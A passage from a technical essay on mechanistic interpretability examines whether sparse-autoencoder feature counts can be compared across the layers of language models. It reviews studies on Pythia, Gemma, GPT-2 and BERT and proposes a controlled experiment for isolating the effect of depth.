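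A comparison with random weights is another reason for caution. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs with 32,768 latents explained 70% to 82% of the variance in the residual stream layers of Pythia-70M. The range was 63% to 80% for a version of the model that kept the original embedding but had random weights in every other layer.

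The random version therefore varied across a range of 17 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained one. The random version's layers were never trained, so its variation can't come from some layers learning more features than others. A 12-point difference between layers in the trained version doesn't have to come from learned features either. The paper doesn't match the values to particular layers, so we can't tell whether they rise and fall at the same depths in both versions.

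### What a residual-stream count includes

Even with equal bias, counts at two depths may not measure the same thing. The residual stream carries features forward, so it can contain more features at a late layer than at an early one even if the late layer computed no more of them. Suppose the stream starts with 50,000 features, each of 32 layers adds 1,000 new ones, and nothing removes any. The count at the end is 82,000, 64% higher than at the start, though every layer contributed equally. SAEs trained on what each layer adds to the stream would find the same number at every depth.

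A count can also fall without any feature disappearing. If a feature keeps its strength while the activation vectors grow tenfold in length, its share of the variance falls 100-fold. An SAE with a limited number of active latents may then leave the feature out, even if a later layer could still read it.

Switching to MLP outputs avoids the carried-over features, but it can split one feature among several layers. Lieberum and colleagues list as an open problem this *cross-layer superposition*, in which neurons in several layers jointly produce a feature. For example, five layers might each add 0.2 to a feature's strength. An SAE with a cutoff of 0.3 would miss this feature at all five MLP outputs, but one trained on the residual stream could detect it after the second layer. With a cutoff of 0.1, all five output SAEs would detect it, and adding up their counts would count one feature five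 times.

A given reconstruction error also matters more at some sites than at others. In the Gemma models, replacing the residual stream with a reconstruction raised the prediction loss more than replacing an MLP or attention output, although the share of variance missed was similar. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because each output is only a small part of the stream. Under the same limit on prediction loss, the residual stream would need a more accurate dictionary than the MLP output at the same depth.

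In the GPT-2 table, layer 11 has a lower reconstruction error than layers 7 to 10 but the highest prediction loss of any layer. Layer 11 therefore appears easy or hard depending on whether the researcher holds reconstruction error or prediction loss fixed.

### Latents that persist, appear or vanish

A better approach would be to follow individual features from layer to layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024) trained a single SAE on residual-stream vectors from every layer of a model. This SAE's reconstruction error was comparable to that of SAEs trained on one layer each.

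This suggests that layers share many directions. If each layer had entirely separate features, the shared dictionary would have had to divide its latents among the layers, which should have raised the error. The test isn't very sensitive, because error falls only slowly as dictionaries grow, but it is a reason not to count a model's features by adding up the dictionaries of different layers. The larger residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B have 131,072 latents each, or 5.5 million across 42 layers. If the layers shared all their features, the model could have as few as 131,072.

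However, for a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token. The same latent might therefore count toward an early layer on one text and a late layer on another. In larger models, more latents were active at several layers, which is consistent with the greater similarity between these models' residual-stream vectors at adjacent layers.

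A feature might also persist but change direction. To test this, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's activations into the format of the final layer. If latents stopped being active mainly because features changed direction, this translation should have kept them active across more layers. The researchers were surprised that it didn't clearly do so. But the tuned lens is trained to help predict the next token, so it may poorly align features that matter little for that prediction.

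*Crosscoders*, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, allow a latent's direction to change between layers. A crosscoder reads the activations of several layers at once, computes one activation for each latent, and reconstructs every layer's activations using a separate decoder vector for each latent at each layer. The length of that vector measures how strongly the latent is present at that layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents had a particular layer where they were strongest. Some faded quickly on either side, while many remained fairly strong across most of the network.

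This shows gradual change, but counting the features at each layer requires a cutoff on decoder length. Suppose a latent's decoder lengths at five consecutive layers are 0.1, 0.6, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. The latent is present at three layers with a cutoff of 0.4 and at four with a cutoff of 0.15. A different cutoff could change both the counts and the layer where they peak.

Other researchers train a separate SAE for each layer and then look for matching latents across layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) tests such matches by skipping a layer of the model and using the matched latents to approximate that layer's output. Matching all the latents accurately became harder when more than 100 were active at once, so a layer with denser activity could seem to share fewer features with its neighbors for that reason alone.

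Latents can also fail to match between two SAEs trained on the same layer. In the Pythia-160M layer studied by Paulo and Belrose, two SAEs that differed only in their seed shared 42% of their latents. A study that reports how many latents persist, appear or vanish between layers needs a same-layer baseline like this one. For example, if SAEs on two adjacent layers shared 30% of their latents, comparison with the 42% baseline would suggest that about 71% (30/42) of the features had persisted, rather than 30%.

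### Word fragments in early layers

There are also reasons to expect early and middle layers to differ. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text from small sets of neurons in seven Pythia models. In early layers, recognizing a particular compound word or word fragment took a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated words or fragments. In middle layers, some broader properties, such as whether the text is in French, seemed to have a dedicated neuron.

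This fits what early layers have to do. Words often span several tokens, so a model has to recognize many combinations of neighboring tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and if only one in 10,000 had its own feature, there would be 250,000 such features. Two particular pairs rarely occur at the same position, so their features can share neurons with little interference.

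But the experiment concerns how neurons represent chosen properties, not how many properties the layer represents. A middle layer with a dedicated French neuron may also have thousands of rarer features that share neurons. Comparisons of neurons also don't carry over to the residual stream, where features from early layers may still be present many layers later.

Later results suggest that the division between word fragments in early layers and concepts in later ones is less sharp. Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction error by position in the text at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, well past the early layers. For the attention output and residual stream, the error rose through the text before leveling off. For the MLP output, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. They suggest that much of the processing in MLP layers involves short sequences of tokens, which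 need little context. In GPT-2, some of the latents that rarely reappeared from one run to the next responded to word fragments at layer 7 of 12.

Some early features may not be learned by the layers. In Heap and colleagues' random networks, most latents responded to individual tokens, so a large count in an early layer could partly reflect the size of the vocabulary. Comparing each layer with its random-weights version could show how much.

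Cammarata claimed in 2026 that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. If this is right and holds at every depth, early neurons can't usually be shared among many unrelated word fragments. Measuring the percentage separately for each layer of one model, including neurons tied to word fragments, would test both Cammarata's claim and the claim that early neurons are shared.

### Profiles with different shapes

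The published profiles disagree about where a network is most complex:

| Measurement | Network and site | Profile with depth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 and error at a fixed penalty | GPT-2 Small, residual stream | both rise through most of the network and are lower at the last layer than at their peaks |
| Number of strongly active features | four small BERT models | rises, then falls in the last layers |
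| Error at a fixed L0 | SmolLM2-135M, residual stream | lowest at layer 11 of 30, highest at the end |
| Error at a fixed L0 | Geneformer | lowest at layers 3 and 4 of 18, highest at the end |
| Error at a fixed L0 | Pythia models, MLP input and output | generally highest at intermediate layers |
| Effective number of features | Pythia-70M, three sites | two rises and two falls |
| Intrinsic dimension | many language models | usually one peak, at varying depths |

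Several of these measures rise and then fall with depth, but most of those don't estimate the number of features, so they don't independently confirm that it peaks. Deng and colleagues suggest that BERT detects more high-level features as depth increases and then keeps only the important ones for its prediction. Their measure covers the features active on one input, so it would also rise if the same features became active more often.

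Under the capacity bounds, a layer can represent fewer features when more of them are active at once. If every layer were full, the layers with the most active features would have the fewest features in total. A peak in L0 or intrinsic dimension could therefore accompany a rise, a fall or no change in N.

Only the effective number of features in Pythia-70M comes close to a count of what a layer has available, and its values depend on SAEs whose quality varied greatly between layers. For the same SAEs, L0 can also limit plain counts of alive latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which introduced these SAEs, counts a latent as alive if it is active at least once in a batch of 512 tokens. The SAE for the first MLP output has an L0 of 5, so at most 2,560 latents, or 8% of the dictionary, could count as alive. At MLP 3, where L0 is 160, there is no such limit. Farnik and colleagues instead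 checked for activity over the preceding 10 million tokens of training, so L0 limits their counts much less.

The profiles also give little information about run-to-run error. The SmolLM2 suite used one seed. Bereska and colleagues repeated their Pythia-70M measurements with three seeds, but the seeds changed only the order in which texts were drawn. Every repeat used the same SAEs, so the variation between repeats does not include any difference that retraining the SAEs would make.

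With few layers, some patterns are likely to appear by chance. If six layers had unrelated random values, the highest would be at one of the four interior layers two-thirds of the time. The profile would have an average of 2.7 turning points, where it switches from rising to falling or back. A profile with two rises and two falls has three, so this shape alone isn't evidence of a pattern, although the differences may still be too large to be noise. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the GPT-2 trend, in which both L0 and the error increased over the first ten layers. Ten unrelated values would be in increasing order only once in about 3.6 million cases.

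The evidence supports the argument's first premise, that measurements differ between layers, but not the full argument. Although the difference in GPT-2 almost certainly isn't random, none of these studies shows that its measurement has the same bias at every depth.

### An experiment that would isolate depth

Existing methods could test the argument much more directly than they have so far. The experiment would need an open model, the same texts at every layer, and separate analyses for the residual stream and MLP outputs. It could proceed in six steps:

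1. Rescale the activations at each layer to the same mean squared length, remove the dominant direction, and take all the vectors before the final normalization.
2. At each layer, train SAEs of several sizes, with several values of L0 and several seeds. Choose L0 at each layer by the same test, such as the overlap between latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured, and not by using the same number everywhere.
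3. Add a known set of artificial sparse features to the activations at each layer, with the same frequencies and relative strengths, and measure what share of them the SAE recovers.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on a version of the model with the original embedding and random weights elsewhere.
5. Compare latents between layers, using the agreement between seeds on one layer as the baseline for persistence.
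6. Repeat the experiment on models trained from different random starting weights, since a profile might be specific to one model.

The artificial features in step 3 would test the premise that the bias is equal across layers. Suppose an SAE recovers 60% of them at an early layer and 45% at a late one, and researchers find 12,000 reproducible latents at the early layer and 10,000 at the late one. Dividing by the recovery rates gives 20,000 and about 22,200, so the late layer would have more features despite the lower raw count. The correction assumes that real features are as easy to recover as artificial ones with the same frequency and strength. To make this more plausible, the artificial set should include correlated features and features that appear only when a more general feature is present.

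Error curves could give a second estimate of the ratio of feature counts between two layers, but only if they depart from a pure power law. If one layer had twice as many features as another, each half as common, its error curve should be the same curve shifted to dictionaries twice as large. For a pure power law, that shift looks exactly like raising the curve. With the exponent that Gao and colleagues fitted at an L0 of 32, if the part of the error that shrinks with dictionary size is 10% higher at every size, the layer could need 1.8 times as many latents, or the features the SAE misses could carry slightly more of the variance.

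Researchers could also test this without SAEs. Shi and colleagues define a *packing degree*, the number of features per dimension that a decoder can read back, for a fixed class of decoders, distribution of feature values and tolerance. Researchers could fix a list of, for example, 10,000 labeled properties, train the same kind of decoder for each property at every layer, and count the properties for which the decoder explains at least 95% of the variance. This wouldn't give the total number of features, because the list would leave out any that people hadn't thought of. But it would apply the same definition at every depth, and it could show whether word fragments become unreadable as more abstract properties appear.

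The number of SAEs would be manageable for a small model. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so four dictionary sizes, three values of L0 and three seeds would require 936 SAEs for the residual stream, and including the random-weights version would double that to 1,872. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000, though their project used over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Keeping the dictionaries below a million latents would reduce the computation needed, but would leave the rarest features out of the comparison.
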